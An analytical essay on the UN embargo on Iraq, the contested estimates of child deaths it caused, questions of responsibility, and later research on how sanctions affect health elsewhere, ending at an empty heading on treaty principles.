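The embargo on Iraq lasted from August 1990 to May 2003, and most writers who argue about putting pressure on a whole population have it in mind. For much of that time, its critics and defenders both accepted that about half a million children had died because of it, a figure that is probably far too high. The embargo still did great harm to people who had no say in what their government did, and the governments that maintained it had warning of this within months.

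### How the embargo worked

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661, which banned nearly all trade and financial dealings with Iraq and occupied Kuwait. The resolution exempted medicine, but it allowed food only "in humanitarian circumstances" and under tight control. An American-led naval force stopped and searched ships going to and from Iraq.

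The Council first imposed the embargo to make Iraq leave Kuwait. After a coalition led by the United States forced Iraq out in a six-week war that began on 17 January 1991, the Council kept the embargo for a different purpose. In April, Resolution 687 lifted the ban on food but tied the end of the other restrictions mainly to the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons under UN supervision. The resolution had no expiry date, so the embargo would last until the Council voted to end it, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

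The United States seemed to want more than disarmament. In October 1998 it adopted the Iraq Liberation Act, which called for Saddam Hussein's removal. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, from the advocacy group Geneva International Centre for Justice, treats regime change as the embargo's real purpose from the start, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. But a government that expects to stay under sanctions whatever it does has little reason to comply, and by 1998 Iraq had grounds to expect this.

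In August 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell some oil to pay for food, and Iraq refused. The Council tried again in April 1995 with Resolution 986, which created the Oil-for-Food Programme, and Iraq took another year to agree to the terms. The first food arrived in March 1997 and the first medicine in May. The programme worked like this:

1. Iraq sold a limited amount of oil, at first $2 billion worth every six months.
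2. The buyers paid into an account that Iraq could not draw on freely.
3. Two-thirds of the money paid for relief supplies, and most of the rest went to reparations for the invasion of Kuwait.
4. Iraq submitted its purchase contracts to a committee of the Security Council's fifteen members, any of whom could put a contract on hold.
5. The Iraqi government distributed the goods in the centre and south. UN agencies distributed them in the three Kurdish governorates of the north, which the Iraqi army had left in 1992.

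Iraq had about 22 million people, so the first allowance came to roughly $120 per person a year. The Security Council raised the limit on oil sales in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999.

By then the holds were doing more damage than the limit. Global Policy Forum, a non-governmental organisation that followed the Security Council, complained that the United States imposed almost all of them, for political reasons, and that Iraq had therefore done little to repair its water, electricity and health systems. But the contracts were hard to judge, because much of what a waterworks or a hospital needs can also be used in weapons. Chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, is also a poison gas. In May 2002 the Council decided that Iraq could buy anything not on a list of dual-use goods, and that only the listed goods needed separate review. On 22 May 2003, two months after American and British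 troops invaded, the Council ended most of the embargo.

### From oil revenue to taps and clinics

Iraq was extremely vulnerable to an oil embargo. Before the 1991 war, oil provided about two-thirds of its national income and almost all of its government's budget, and the country imported about 70 percent of its food (Dyson 2006, *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990*).

*Sanctions Against Iraq*, by the human rights group Center for Economic and Social Rights (CESR), reports that the government then lost its revenue and the currency lost most of its value. Real earnings fell by about 90 percent in the first year of sanctions, which was also the year of the war, and by about another 40 percent between 1991 and 1996. Someone who earned the equivalent of $100 in 1990 would have earned about $6 in 1996.

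The government began rationing food for every household in September 1990. The rations probably prevented much worse, but they were not enough to live on. GICJ, drawing on a book by the UN official Hans von Sponeck, puts the daily food supply before the embargo at about 3,375 calories a person and the subsidised ration in 1991 at about 1,300. Families had to buy the rest at rapidly rising prices. The government took idle land from its owners and lent farmers more money. Farm output grew by 24 percent in a year, but people still went hungry. UNICEF reported in 1999 that the proportion of underweight children under five had doubled since 1991.

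Unsafe water was the other great danger. In January 1991 the US Defense Intelligence Agency noted that the embargo covered the chlorine and aluminium sulphate Iraq needed to treat its water, and that stocks were already very low. The agency expected the water system to break down by about June, possibly with epidemics of cholera, hepatitis and typhoid. Allied bombing put most of the pumping and sewage plants out of action, and the embargo kept out the parts and chemicals needed to repair and run them. By one estimate, the share of Iraqis with clean drinking water fell from 90 percent in 1990 to 41 percent in 1999.

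A survey of 14,676 young children in 2000 gives some idea of the embargo's effects. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* (Siziya, Muula and Rudatsikira, 2009) reports that 21 percent of them had had diarrhoea in the previous two weeks. Children in homes with piped water had odds of diarrhoea about a third higher than children whose families drank from rivers or unprotected wells. Siziya and colleagues suggest that the water and sewage plants were not working, which meant that tap water could contain sewage.

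Medicine was exempt from the embargo throughout, yet half of the diagnostic and treatment equipment in hospitals didn't work for lack of spare parts, according to a study that Siziya and colleagues cite. The exemption allowed Iraq to buy medicine, but the embargo had taken away nearly all the money to pay for it. Iraq's health ministry estimated in 2003 that health funding had fallen by 90 percent during the 1990s. Even donations needed an export licence. In 2005 the US Treasury fined Voices in the Wilderness, an American peace group, $20,000 for taking medicine and other supplies to Iraqis without one.

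Iraq's decline began before the embargo. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq*, citing the health ministry's estimate, dates the economic collapse to about 1980 and reports that real income per head fell by 57 percent during the war with Iran. Dyson, however, has little doubt that living and health conditions held up during that war. Both may be right if the government borrowed to protect its people, since Iraq ended the war deep in debt and could borrow no more when the embargo came.

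### Counting the children who died

Young children are among the first to die when food and clean water run short, so researchers used their death rate to measure the harm to civilians in Iraq. The under-five mortality rate is the number of children who die before their fifth birthday per 1,000 live births. To count the extra deaths a disaster caused, a researcher estimates this rate and subtracts the rate that would have held without the disaster, a number nobody can observe.

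Small differences in either the actual child death rate or the rate assumed without sanctions greatly change the estimated death toll. Tony Blair told Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war in 2010 that a rate of 130 per 1,000 had meant about 90,000 child deaths a year, which implies about 700,000 births a year. With that many births, every 10 deaths per 1,000 births between the two rates adds about 7,000 deaths a year to the estimate, or some 55,000 over eight years.

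The earliest national estimate came from the International Study Team, 87 researchers who travelled to all parts of Iraq in 1991. CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991) states that they worked without Iraqi interference or supervision. Their interviewers, mostly Jordanian students, asked mothers about every birth since 1985. They found a death rate among these children of 43 per 1,000 for the years before 1991 and 128 for the first eight months of 1991, or about 46,900 extra deaths. But those months included the bombing, two uprisings and the flight of refugees, so the survey can't isolate the embargo's effect, and it doesn't cover the following twelve years.

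*Truth and death in Iraq under sanctions* (Spagat, 2010) traces the first estimate of half a million child deaths to a 1995 survey of Baghdad. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) ran the survey with interviewers from the Iraqi government, and the child death rate appeared to have risen from 41 per 1,000 to 198. Two researchers, Zaidi and Fawzi, applied the result to the whole country, attributed all of the increase to sanctions and estimated that 567,000 children had died.

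In 1996 Sarah Zaidi checked the results by repeating the interviews in 20 of the 64 neighbourhoods, this time with a foreign supervisor and a Jordanian interviewer on every team. The teams confirmed nine of the deaths recorded in 1995 but failed to confirm 65, and the new rate was 38. In 1997 she talked again to 26 women who had changed their accounts. Nine returned to their first version and thirteen kept to their second. The other four had miscarried or had stillbirths, which the 1995 interviewers had recorded as child deaths. Zaidi partly retracted the estimate and concluded that the true rate lay between the results of her two surveys. She later told Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, that she thought some Iraqi interviewers had recorded deaths that never happened.

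In *Morbidity and Mortality among Iraqi Children from 1990 to 1998* (1999), the epidemiologist Richard Garfield drew on 22 existing field studies, including 36 assessments of children's nutrition, rather than conducting his own survey. He used a statistical model to estimate how many deaths the conditions found in those studies would cause. *A multivariate method for estimating mortality rates among children under 5 years* (2000) describes a similar method, which uses logistic regression to estimate death rates from health and social indicators. Garfield estimated 100,000 to 227,000 extra deaths, mostly from diarrhoea and respiratory infections, and later raised the figure to 350,000. The reliability of such estimates depends on the quality of the studies used in the model.

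UNICEF carried out the largest survey early in 1999. It covered about 24,000 households in the centre and south and 14,000 in the north. Interviewers asked each mother for the dates of all her children's births and any deaths. The Iraqi government provided the interviewers in the centre and south, women who were junior doctors or recent medical graduates. A panel of outside experts found no problems with the data. The under-five death rate in the centre and south rose from 56 per 1,000 in 1984–89 to 131 in 1994–99. UNICEF's director said there would have been half a million fewer deaths between 1991 and 1998 if the rate had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

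That statement covered everything that had happened since 1990, including the war, but many people repeated its figure as the number of children killed by sanctions.

In 2003 Mohamed Ali, John Blacker and Gareth Jones used the same interviews to calculate a death rate for each year, and estimated between 380,000 and 480,000 extra deaths. Siziya and colleagues describe this range as 95 percent certain, but it reflects two assumptions about what would have happened without war and sanctions, not a margin of error. The lower figure assumes that the rate would have stayed at its late-1980s level, and the higher one assumes that it would have kept falling. Both depend on UNICEF's interviews being right about the 1990s.

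Mason and colleagues, a working group of the UN's inquiry into the Oil-for-Food Programme, doubted UNICEF's data on child mortality, which they suggested the Iraqi government might have tampered with. They relied instead on Iraq's 1997 census, which had asked women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. They found that child mortality had risen only about 10 percent in the early 1990s, and estimated 45,000 to 68,000 extra deaths for 1991 to 1996. Dyson disagreed in 2006. He thought UNICEF's data were of fair quality and estimated 670,000 to 880,000 extra deaths through 2003.

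| Estimate | Evidence | Years | Extra deaths under five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaidi and Fawzi, 1995 | Survey of Baghdad | 1990–95 | 567,000 (partly retracted in 1997) |
| Garfield, 1999 | Model based on field studies | 1990–98 | 100,000 to 227,000 |
| UNICEF, 1999 | National survey | 1991–98 | 500,000 |
| Ali, Blacker and Jones, 2003 | UNICEF's survey | 1991–98 | 380,000 to 480,000 |
| Mason and colleagues, 2005 | Censuses of 1987 and 1997 | 1991–96 | 45,000 to 68,000 |
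| Dyson, 2006 | Mainly the 1991 and 1999 surveys | 1991–2003 | 670,000 to 880,000 (later abandoned) |

### The surveys after 2003

After Saddam's fall, researchers collected full birth histories across Iraq in 2004, 2006 and 2011. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares the results with UNICEF's earlier figures. None of the three surveys shows a large rise in child deaths after 1990, and all of them put the rate for 1995 to 2000 at about 40 per 1,000. The organisers of the 2004 survey were so suspicious of their low figures that they sent interviewers back to every household, and the figures were still low.

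Dyson had already changed his mind by 2009, when he published *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq*. In 2017 he and Valeria Cetorelli called the rigging of UNICEF's survey "an especially masterful fraud". With little publicity, the UN's own demographers had raised their estimate of Iraq's life expectancy in 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

In *A response to criticism of our estimates of under-5 mortality in Iraq*, Blacker, Ali and Jones (2007) defended the UNICEF survey against Mason's group. They argued that the data were internally coherent, that the independent survey of 1991 supported them, and that demographers had rejected the type of question used in the census as unreliable thirty years earlier. UNICEF staff had supervised the interviewers. Blacker's group also argued that anyone who invented dead children would have had to invent births too, which would have distorted the normal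 spacing between a mother's children, and they saw no such distortion.

The point about birth spacing is a good one and does not seem to have been fully answered. The agreement with the 1991 survey is weaker than it looks, because the rate of 128 covers eight months of war and revolt, while the nearly identical rate of 131 covers 1994 to 1999. The 2007 paper addresses the working group's census figures, so it does not refute the household surveys that came later.

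Forgotten deaths can't easily explain why the later surveys show no sudden rise in child mortality in the 1990s. Mothers do forget or leave out some children who died long ago, and Dyson and Cetorelli accept that this lowers the rates for earlier years. But Spagat compared UNICEF's rates with those of the 2004 and 2006 surveys and found that the gap, as a ratio, was about twice as wide for the 1990s as for the 1980s. If omissions explained this, mothers would have left out recent deaths more often than old ones.

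The strongest sign that something was wrong with UNICEF's survey comes from comparing it with a later one, region by region. In the north, where UNICEF worked without Saddam's officials, the two roughly agree, with UNICEF finding 68 deaths per 1,000 and the later survey 78. In the centre and south, where the government supplied UNICEF's interviewers, UNICEF found 130 and the later survey 56.

So the high figures for the centre and south are very probably wrong. The government probably falsified them, since it wanted the embargo lifted and was able to interfere. An Iraqi doctor told a journalist in 2003 that his hospital had kept dead children in the morgue until there were enough for a mass funeral, and that the parents received rice and flour in return. But Dyson and Cetorelli go too far in calling the fraud "beyond doubt", because they do not know whether it happened in the interviews or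 when clerks entered the data, and nobody has produced an order or a confession.

GICJ replied to them in 2017 that UNICEF's staff had been well aware of the risk of manipulation and had guarded against it. It also reported that von Sponeck, who checked Iraqi claims about civilians killed in air strikes, sometimes found them too low. This is a good reason not to dismiss everything Baghdad said. But GICJ offers no new evidence on child deaths and does not explain the later surveys. It also claims that UNICEF estimated 1.5 million deaths from sanctions, a figure far above anything in UNICEF's survey.

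People may have died because of the embargo even if the death rate stayed at 40. If the rate would have averaged 30 without the embargo, the arithmetic above gives about 55,000 extra deaths over eight years, but nobody knows whether it would have been that low. Dyson and Cetorelli attribute Iraq's slow progress to Saddam's whole period in power and think sanctions were a very small part of the country's troubles. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because no survey can separate the effects of the embargo from those of the rest of his rule. Studies that compare many countries, such as *Effects of international sanctions on age specific mortality*, do find that sanctions raise death rates.

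### Who was responsible

When people still believed the high death figures, they argued about who was to blame. Those who blamed Baghdad often pointed to the Kurdish north, where the same embargo applied and child mortality had fallen. David Cortright, who studies sanctions, attributed tens of thousands of deaths in the rest of the country to Saddam's mishandling of relief.

Others replied that conditions were different in the north, which received more relief money per person and had borders that were easier to smuggle across. MERIP's *UNICEF Establishes Blame in Iraq* (1999) reports that UNICEF itself rejected the comparison because Oil-for-Food had started too recently to have much effect on death rates for 1994 to 1999.

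The best-known arguments for blaming Saddam and for blaming the UN relied on the same mortality figures. If the later surveys are right, both sides were explaining a difference that did not exist, since mortality in the north was probably higher than in the rest of Iraq, not lower.

The Iraqi government rejected a UN offer in 1991 to let it sell oil and was slow to accept another in 1995. Later it sold oil vouchers at low prices in return for a secret share of the profits, and tried to keep the benefits of relief from the mostly Shia south. A doctor told a journalist that the authorities had ordered staff to leave donated vaccines unused until they expired, and had then brought in television cameras to blame the UN.

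On the other side, the philosopher Ramon Das applied several ethical theories and concluded that the Security Council bore the main responsibility under all of them. The Council imposed the embargo, kept it for a new purpose after the war, and let its members block repairs. The UN Secretariat also ran the relief programme badly. Von Sponeck wrote that the official 2005 investigation found weak management but no institutional misuse of funds, although the investigators accused the programme's director of taking $147,184 in bribes, which he denied.

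Blaming Saddam more does not mean blaming the Security Council less. Suppose a court freezes the bank account of a violent man who has children, knowing that he will feed himself first. If the children go hungry, he has wronged them terribly, but the court cannot dismiss a complaint about them just by blaming him. It has to try to get food to them some other way. If he blocks every way, it must decide whether the freeze is still worth it, counting the children's hunger in full.

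Responsibility for the suffering in Iraq also changed over time. In early 1991, the war and the government's suppression of the uprisings probably did the most damage. From late 1991 to 1996, the main obstacle to relief was Saddam's refusal of the Security Council's offer to allow oil sales. The Council's alternative was to give free use of the oil money to a ruler who had invaded two neighbours and gassed a Kurdish town. But the people who went hungry had not refused the offer, and the Council waited almost four years to make a new one. After 1997, the countries imposing the sanctions had much less excuse. When an American official put a hold on a contract for a water pump that Iraq had asked to buy with its own money, the United States was responsible for the lack of a pump.

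### What officials knew and said

Denis Halliday, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Iraq, resigned in October 1998 after 34 years with the organisation, saying he didn't want to run a programme that met the definition of genocide. The legal scholar Mario Bettati rejected the word, and he was probably right, since genocide requires an intention to destroy a group. Halliday's successor, von Sponeck, also resigned, as did Jutta Burghardt, the head of the World Food Programme in Iraq. Von Sponeck said that the sanctions were "punishing the wrong people", which seems right even if UNICEF's figures were badly wrong.

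Madeleine Albright's remark is the most famous. On 12 May 1996, when she was the American ambassador to the UN, Lesley Stahl of CBS told her that half a million children had reportedly died and asked whether the price was worth it. Albright called it a very hard choice, but said "we think the price is worth it". Stahl's number came from the Baghdad survey, which Zaidi partly retracted soon afterwards. Albright later wrote that she had fallen into a trap and "said something I did not mean". She regretted sounding cruel and blamed Saddam for the suffering.

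She had no special knowledge of the deaths, so her critics were wrong to take her answer as an admission that they were real. The answer is still damning, because either she believed the number and thought the embargo justified anyway, or she did not know whether it was true. Her government had helped keep the embargo in force for almost six years and should have had its own estimate by then.

Fourteen years later Blair used the high child death rate from UNICEF's 1999 survey to defend the invasion, telling the inquiry that removing Saddam had cut the rate from 130 per 1,000 to 40. The Foreign Office and the aid ministry had warned that the survey was of doubtful reliability because Saddam's government had helped to conduct it, but an official in Downing Street did not pass the warning on to Blair. According to Dyson and Cetorelli, child mortality did not fall much after the invasion, because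 it had been lower beforehand than the survey reported.

The harm to civilians was clear even without the half-million figure. In January 1991 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that the water system would fail. In 1993 FAO described a nearly paralyzed economy with chronic hunger and mass unemployment, and in 1995 the malnutrition it observed helped bring about the Oil-for-Food agreement. Some of the embargo's American supporters counted on hunger to make the population unruly. Where that was the plan, hunger was a means, so the doctrine of double effect cannot excuse it.

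### What the embargo achieved

The embargo did not get Iraq out of Kuwait. It had five months to do so, after which the coalition went to war.

The embargo was much more successful at disarming Iraq. Cortright and George Lopez, who defended sanctions against Gordon's criticism, credit it with forcing Iraq to accept weapons inspectors, cutting the money available to Saddam, and keeping out materials he needed for new weapons. The armies that invaded in 2003 did not find the stocks of chemical and biological weapons their governments had described. Saddam told an FBI interrogator that UN sanctions had eliminated his weapons.

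It is less clear that disarmament needed an embargo on everything. An arms embargo with controls on dual-use goods can deny a country weapons materials without affecting its food supply or wages. The full embargo also kept oil money from Saddam, but from 1996 Oil-for-Food controlled that money while letting Iraq spend most of it on relief. The full embargo might have been needed only to press Saddam to admit inspectors, and he stopped cooperating with them in 1998 while it was still in force. Narrower sanctions might have achieved nearly as much with less harm to civilians, though they would probably have been easier to evade, and Saddam did find ways to sell oil illegally.

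The senders also failed to recognise that the sanctions had worked. Inspections collapsed in 1998 and did not resume until November 2002, so for four years nobody outside Iraq could tell whether it had disarmed. The United States and Britain then went to war over weapons that no longer existed. A sanction that is supposed to end when the target complies needs a way to verify compliance, and this would apply to a hidden cluster of AI chips as much as it did to nerve gas.

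### If the high figures are false

Some of the moral case against the embargo depends on how many people it killed. If half a million children died, the embargo was plainly disproportionate, since it killed far more people than Saddam's remaining weapons were likely to. If it killed tens of thousands, whether it was disproportionate depends on how dangerous he would have been with his oil money and without inspectors. A lower death toll also weakens the comparison with a siege. In the sieges Gordon describes, the weakest starve to death, but Iraq's rationing seems to have prevented starvation on the scale people once believed had occurred.

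Gordon's objection to using people as means would apply even if the embargo had killed no one. Christiansen and Powers would still have reason to condemn it too, because they permit temporary hardship but not serious damage to health. A child who is badly undernourished at two may suffer for it at thirty, and mortality surveys don't measure that harm.

Even without the high death toll, the harm to civilians was severe. Wages almost disappeared, and millions of people drank unsafe water. By one estimate, adult literacy fell from 89 percent in 1985 to 57 percent in 1997. Saddam and the wars caused some of this, and these figures also need caution because they come partly from Iraqi officials or from surveys they helped with. But the collapse in earnings followed directly from the loss of oil revenue. Dyson and Cetorelli, who have done the most to discredit the high death toll, accept that the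 sanctions greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine and that living conditions were extremely harsh. The Security Council later turned towards sanctions on named people and goods, partly in response to this harm, and even the lower figures would have justified the change.

The corrected death toll also does not excuse the officials who maintained the embargo while they believed the higher one. Someone who fires into a house he thinks is full of people has done something terrible, even if he later learns that most of them had left. Between 1999 and 2003, the best evidence available was a UNICEF survey that experts had checked and approved, yet the Council left Iraq's water pumps waiting for approval until May 2002.

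## Predicting and reducing harm to civilians

Few governments forecast how sanctions will affect medicine, fuel, food and wages before imposing them, though they could, much as American analysts foresaw the failure of Iraq's water system in 1991. *The impact of economic sanctions on health and health systems* (Pinna Pintor, Suhrcke and Hamelmann, 2023), a review for the World Health Organization, notes that assessing the risk to health is not a regular part of imposing sanctions.

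Forecasters can predict where harm would fall by tracing how a particular sanction would reach a particular population. Death rates in countries that have already been sanctioned give a rough idea of how large that harm might be.

### From the sanction to the clinic

When foreigners stop buying a country's main export, its government loses income and has less money for hospitals, water utilities and nurses' wages. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2019), in *Sanctioned to Death?*, found some evidence that UN sanctions shorten lives partly by reducing public health spending and partly by increasing deaths from cholera. Governments also make cuts that people don't notice immediately. One study that Pinna Pintor and colleagues reviewed found that countries under sanctions spent 8 to 18 percent less on preparing for disasters.

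A country that exports less earns less foreign currency. Its own currency then falls, which makes imported food and drugs more expensive even if no sanction covers them. Families skip meals, sell livestock or take children out of school. Gutmann and colleagues found that life expectancy under sanctions fell more for women than for men, and suggest that families short of money often pay for the treatment of sons and breadwinners first.

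Some imports matter far out of proportion to their price. A hospital can't run an X-ray department without barium or a blood bank without spare parts for its refrigerators. During the 2015 blockade of the border between India and Nepal, Nepal paid an estimated $22.3 million extra for ready-to-use medicines. Sanctions can also block imports of a legal product when no foreign bank will handle the payment. This harm is the hardest to see because a bank that turns away a customer doesn't have to tell anyone.

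| Path | What to find out beforehand | What to watch afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| State revenue | Share of the budget that depends on the exports at risk | Spending on health and water, unpaid public wages |
| Currency and prices | Foreign reserves, share of food that is imported | Exchange rate, food and drug prices, what patients pay themselves |
| Imports | Stocks and number of suppliers for each essential drug, chemical and spare part | Customs records, price per unit, pharmacies that have run out |
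| Banks, insurers and shippers | How many foreign banks still handle the country's payments | Refused payments, cancelled shipments, late deliveries |

The damage sanctions do depends on the country. Pinna Pintor and colleagues think a sanction causes a general slump only if the lost trade is large, firms can't find other routes, and the government can't or won't reduce the effects. According to one comparison they cite, Cuba and Haiti both kept infant mortality falling under sanctions in the 1990s by giving food to those who needed it most and promoting breastfeeding, though older children in Haiti did worse.

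A narrow measure can also be deadly where people depend on what it stops. An American law meant to cut off money to warlords led buyers to boycott minerals from parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Gutmann and colleagues cite a study by Parker and others that found that infant deaths rose by more than 140 percent in villages near the targeted mines. Pinna Pintor and colleagues warn that some families may have moved away, so the figure may mainly describe those who couldn't leave.

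### Death rates across 152 countries

Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025), in *The Lancet Global Health*, made the largest attempt to measure how sanctions affect death rates. They compiled death rates for seven age groups in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021, and compared years when a country was under American, EU or UN sanctions with years when it wasn't. They allowed for income, schooling, democracy, war and worldwide changes such as better medicine.

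The difficulty is that governments usually impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble. A civil war can bring sanctions and also kill children, and a simple comparison would blame the sanctions for both. The authors used four methods to deal with this:

- They gave more weight to the unsanctioned countries that most resembled the sanctioned ones, a method called entropy balancing.
- They checked whether death rates were already rising in the three years before sanctions began, and found no significant rise.
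- They tested whether the sanctions came before the extra deaths or after them. The sanctions came first.
- They looked for something that makes sanctions more likely but doesn't itself affect health, and chose how differently a country votes from the United States and the EU in the UN General Assembly.

Sanctions raised mortality among children under five by about 9 percent and among people aged 60 to 80 by about 2.4 percent. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and by more than 10 percent from the seventh year on.

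Rodríguez and colleagues then estimated how many people would have died without sanctions and subtracted this from the actual number. For 2012 to 2021 they attribute 564,258 deaths a year (95 percent confidence interval 367,838 to 760,677) to unilateral sanctions, meaning those the United States or the EU imposed without the UN. By their figures, battles killed about 106,000 people a year in the same period.

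The results differ by sender. When the authors included American and EU unilateral sanctions in the same calculation, the American ones had a significant effect in six of the seven age groups and the EU ones in none. UN sanctions had no significant effect in any age group. The authors suggest that the United States can do more damage because so much trade runs through the dollar, and because it sometimes counts on hardship to change a government. UN sanctions in recent decades have mostly been designed to spare civilians. But the authors warn that their data don't rule out a substantial effect from UN sanctions.

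Sanctions on weapons had a significant effect in only two age groups. This is probably the study's closest evidence on denying a specialised good, such as AI chips, though clinics are more likely to need chips than weapons.

### How far to trust the estimate

The figure of 564,258 deaths a year is an estimate, made by applying average percentages to every country under unilateral sanctions, rather than a count of observed deaths. It amounts to 3.6 percent of deaths in those countries, so together they must have had almost 16 million deaths a year, more than a quarter of the world's total, and some of them must be very populous. The main calculation treats a country as either sanctioned or not, so a huge country under mild measures adds far more deaths to the total than a small one under a near-total embargo. An appendix includes tests of how comprehensive sanctions were, but the headline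 figure doesn't use those measures. The figure is better evidence that sanctions kill people than of how many they kill.

*Estimating causal effects of sanctions impacts* (2023) also points out that studies comparing countries have data on perhaps a hundred economies, while a study of wages or health might follow tens of thousands of people. It adds that economists had largely lost faith in similar comparisons of economic growth, but still calls the sanctions studies the best evidence available. The use of UN votes can also be questioned, because a government that votes against Washington may also run its hospitals badly. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their result mostly holds when they account for trade and economic policy.

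The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank that has often criticised American sanctions, funded the *Lancet Global Health* study. Mark Weisbrot, who co-wrote the study, is CEPR's co-director. His co-author Francisco Rodríguez runs a consultancy on Venezuela and has been an expert witness in litigation about the country. An earlier paper by Weisbrot and Jeffrey Sachs attributed more than 40,000 deaths in Venezuela to American sanctions, but a re-examination published by Brookings concluded that its method could not show cause and effect. The *Lancet Global Health* study uses much better methods, and its data are public, so critics can rerun it.

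The published replies to the study are more sympathetic, but *Beyond national resilience* (Sajadi, Moradi-Lakeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that the study's ranking of senders contradicts earlier work. Gutmann and colleagues used the same reweighting method on 98 poorer countries from 1977 to 2012. They found that an average episode of UN sanctions cut life expectancy by 1.2 to 1.4 years, and an average episode of American sanctions by 0.4 to 0.5. To check that they weren't just measuring the effects of bad government, they looked at countries that had been threatened with sanctions but not sanctioned, and found no comparable fall.

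The contradiction may arise because the UN and the United States tend to sanction different kinds of countries. Bad data on Iraq may also contribute. Iraq was under the most severe UN embargo of the period, and UN demographers later raised their estimate of its life expectancy in 2000–2005 by 13 years. If Gutmann and colleagues used the older numbers, their estimate for UN sanctions is too high.

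The evidence from Iran is also hard to reconcile with the averages. Iran has lived under heavy sanctions for much longer than most countries, but Majdzadeh (2026), in *Life expectancy is a late signal of sanctions-related harm*, finds no clear break in its life expectancy when sanctions tightened or eased, and thinks Iran absorbed or delayed some of the harm. The harm may also have been smaller there than the averages suggest, which would make them a poor guide to any single country.

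Other estimates vary widely. One study listed in a table in *Sanctions and Imports of Essential Goods* (2022) puts the loss of life expectancy at 0.3 years, less than a quarter of the highest figure from Gutmann and colleagues. A 2013 study by Allen and Lektzian found no significant loss, although Gutmann and colleagues argue convincingly that it failed to separate the effects of sanctions from those of war.

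Cutting aid has also led to more deaths. Think Global Health reports that, in a study of 88 aid sanctions against 67 countries between 1990 and 2019, deaths of children under five rose by 3.6 percent and deaths of mothers by 6.4 percent.

Pinna Pintor and colleagues found 31 studies that estimated an effect on health. They set aside four that relied on Iraqi surveys suspected of fraud, and 21 of the other 27 found consistent harm. But nearly all had a high risk of bias, and only one of the 185 sources in the review used methods designed to imitate an experiment. Most of the research concerns Iraq, Haiti and Iran. The count of studies also doesn't measure the size of the harm.

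*Direct and indirect effects of economic sanctions on health* (Yazdi-Feyzabadi, Zolfagharnasab and colleagues, 2024) reviews 59 studies, including research in Persian. The reviewers describe profound damage to every part of the health system, but deliberately did not assess the quality of the studies. One of the 59 is a study of Iraqi child deaths that Pinna Pintor and colleagues excluded. Yazdi-Feyzabadi and colleagues' review is useful for identifying the kinds of problems that arise, such as shortages of drugs, staff and research data, but much less useful for judging how often they occur.

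### Medicine in Iran

American sanctions on Iran exempt medicine, yet Iranian patients have repeatedly had trouble getting it. Among the studies that Pinna Pintor and colleagues reviewed, a survey found that pharmacies in Tehran stocked fewer asthma medicines. Another study found that national supplies fell for 13 of 26 drugs. Supplies of imported products fell most, but medicines made in Iran from imported ingredients also became scarcer. Patients with haemophilia and thalassaemia, two inherited blood disorders, did worse at one clinic after sanctions tightened.

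The evidence is mixed. One study of people with epilepsy found no significant change in whether they took their medicine, while a later one found that those on imported drugs more often reported shortages and seizures. Most of these studies treat sanctions as either on or off, although the restrictions on Iran have changed many times.

Much of the harm to civilians comes from overcompliance, in which businesses refuse transactions that sanctions allow. Suppose a bank would earn $300 for handling a payment for insulin bound for Iran. If it thinks there is one chance in ten thousand that the payment will break a rule and bring a $10 million fine, the expected cost is $1,000, so it will refuse even if nobody at the bank wishes Iranians any harm.

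Payment is also only one step at which an order can fail. A shipment may need a manufacturer, two banks, an insurer and a shipping company, and any of them can stop it. If each of the five accepts 80% of such orders, independently of the others, only about a third go through.

Iran's government also bears some responsibility. Pinna Pintor and colleagues cite reports that the government changed subsidies and rules in ways that favoured well-connected drug companies, which may have made shortages worse.

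After the Security Council reimposed sanctions on Iran on 28 September 2025, Al Jazeera's *Sanctions are not a humane alternative to war* claimed that earlier sanctions had "shattered" the country's health system. This seems inconsistent with Iran's steady life expectancy, but many patients can miss treatment, pay too much or have more seizures without a visible change in life expectancy. Majdzadeh cites a study of 28 indicators over 20 years that found this pattern in Iran, with repeated pressure on access and cost but no clear effect on many of the main causes of death. He therefore argues that monitors should track medicine shortages, delayed orders and interrupted treatment, and WHO commissioned him to develop a tool for doing so.

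### Why exemptions fail, and Resolution 2664

Exemptions also fail because of how governments administer them. Exporters usually need a licence, and officials have to decide what counts as medicine. American rules of 1992 required shipments to Cuba to undergo federal inspection on Cuban soil. Officials once refused nitroglycerine paste for Iraqi heart patients because they mistakenly believed it could be used in bombs. They also refused Cuba spare parts for breast X-ray machines, citing a risk of "medical terrorism".

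An exemption from sanctions allows a country to import a good but doesn't provide the money to buy it, as Iraq's hospitals found. It also doesn't usually cover everything the good depends on. Vaccines need refrigeration, which needs electricity, and power stations need parts that may be banned. If the state runs the hospitals, a ban on dealing with officials can block an otherwise legal delivery.

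UN asset freezes forbid anyone to make money or goods available to a listed person or group, so an aid agency that paid such a group a port fee or local tax while delivering food could break the law. In December 2022 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid, or for other work that meets basic human needs, from UN asset freezes. Aid agencies do not have to ask permission each time. For the sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda the exemption was to last only two years, but the Council kept it in place in December 2024 with Resolution 2761.

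The resolution is an improvement but has large gaps. It covers asset freezes, not trade bans or restrictions on whole industries. It protects the UN, established humanitarian organisations and those working with them, so it does little for a company that imports insulin to sell in its own pharmacies. It doesn't bind the United States or the EU when they impose their own sanctions, though both have adopted similar exemptions for some programmes. It also can't make banks handle permitted transactions that they consider too risky.

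### Six principles for a treaty on sanctions

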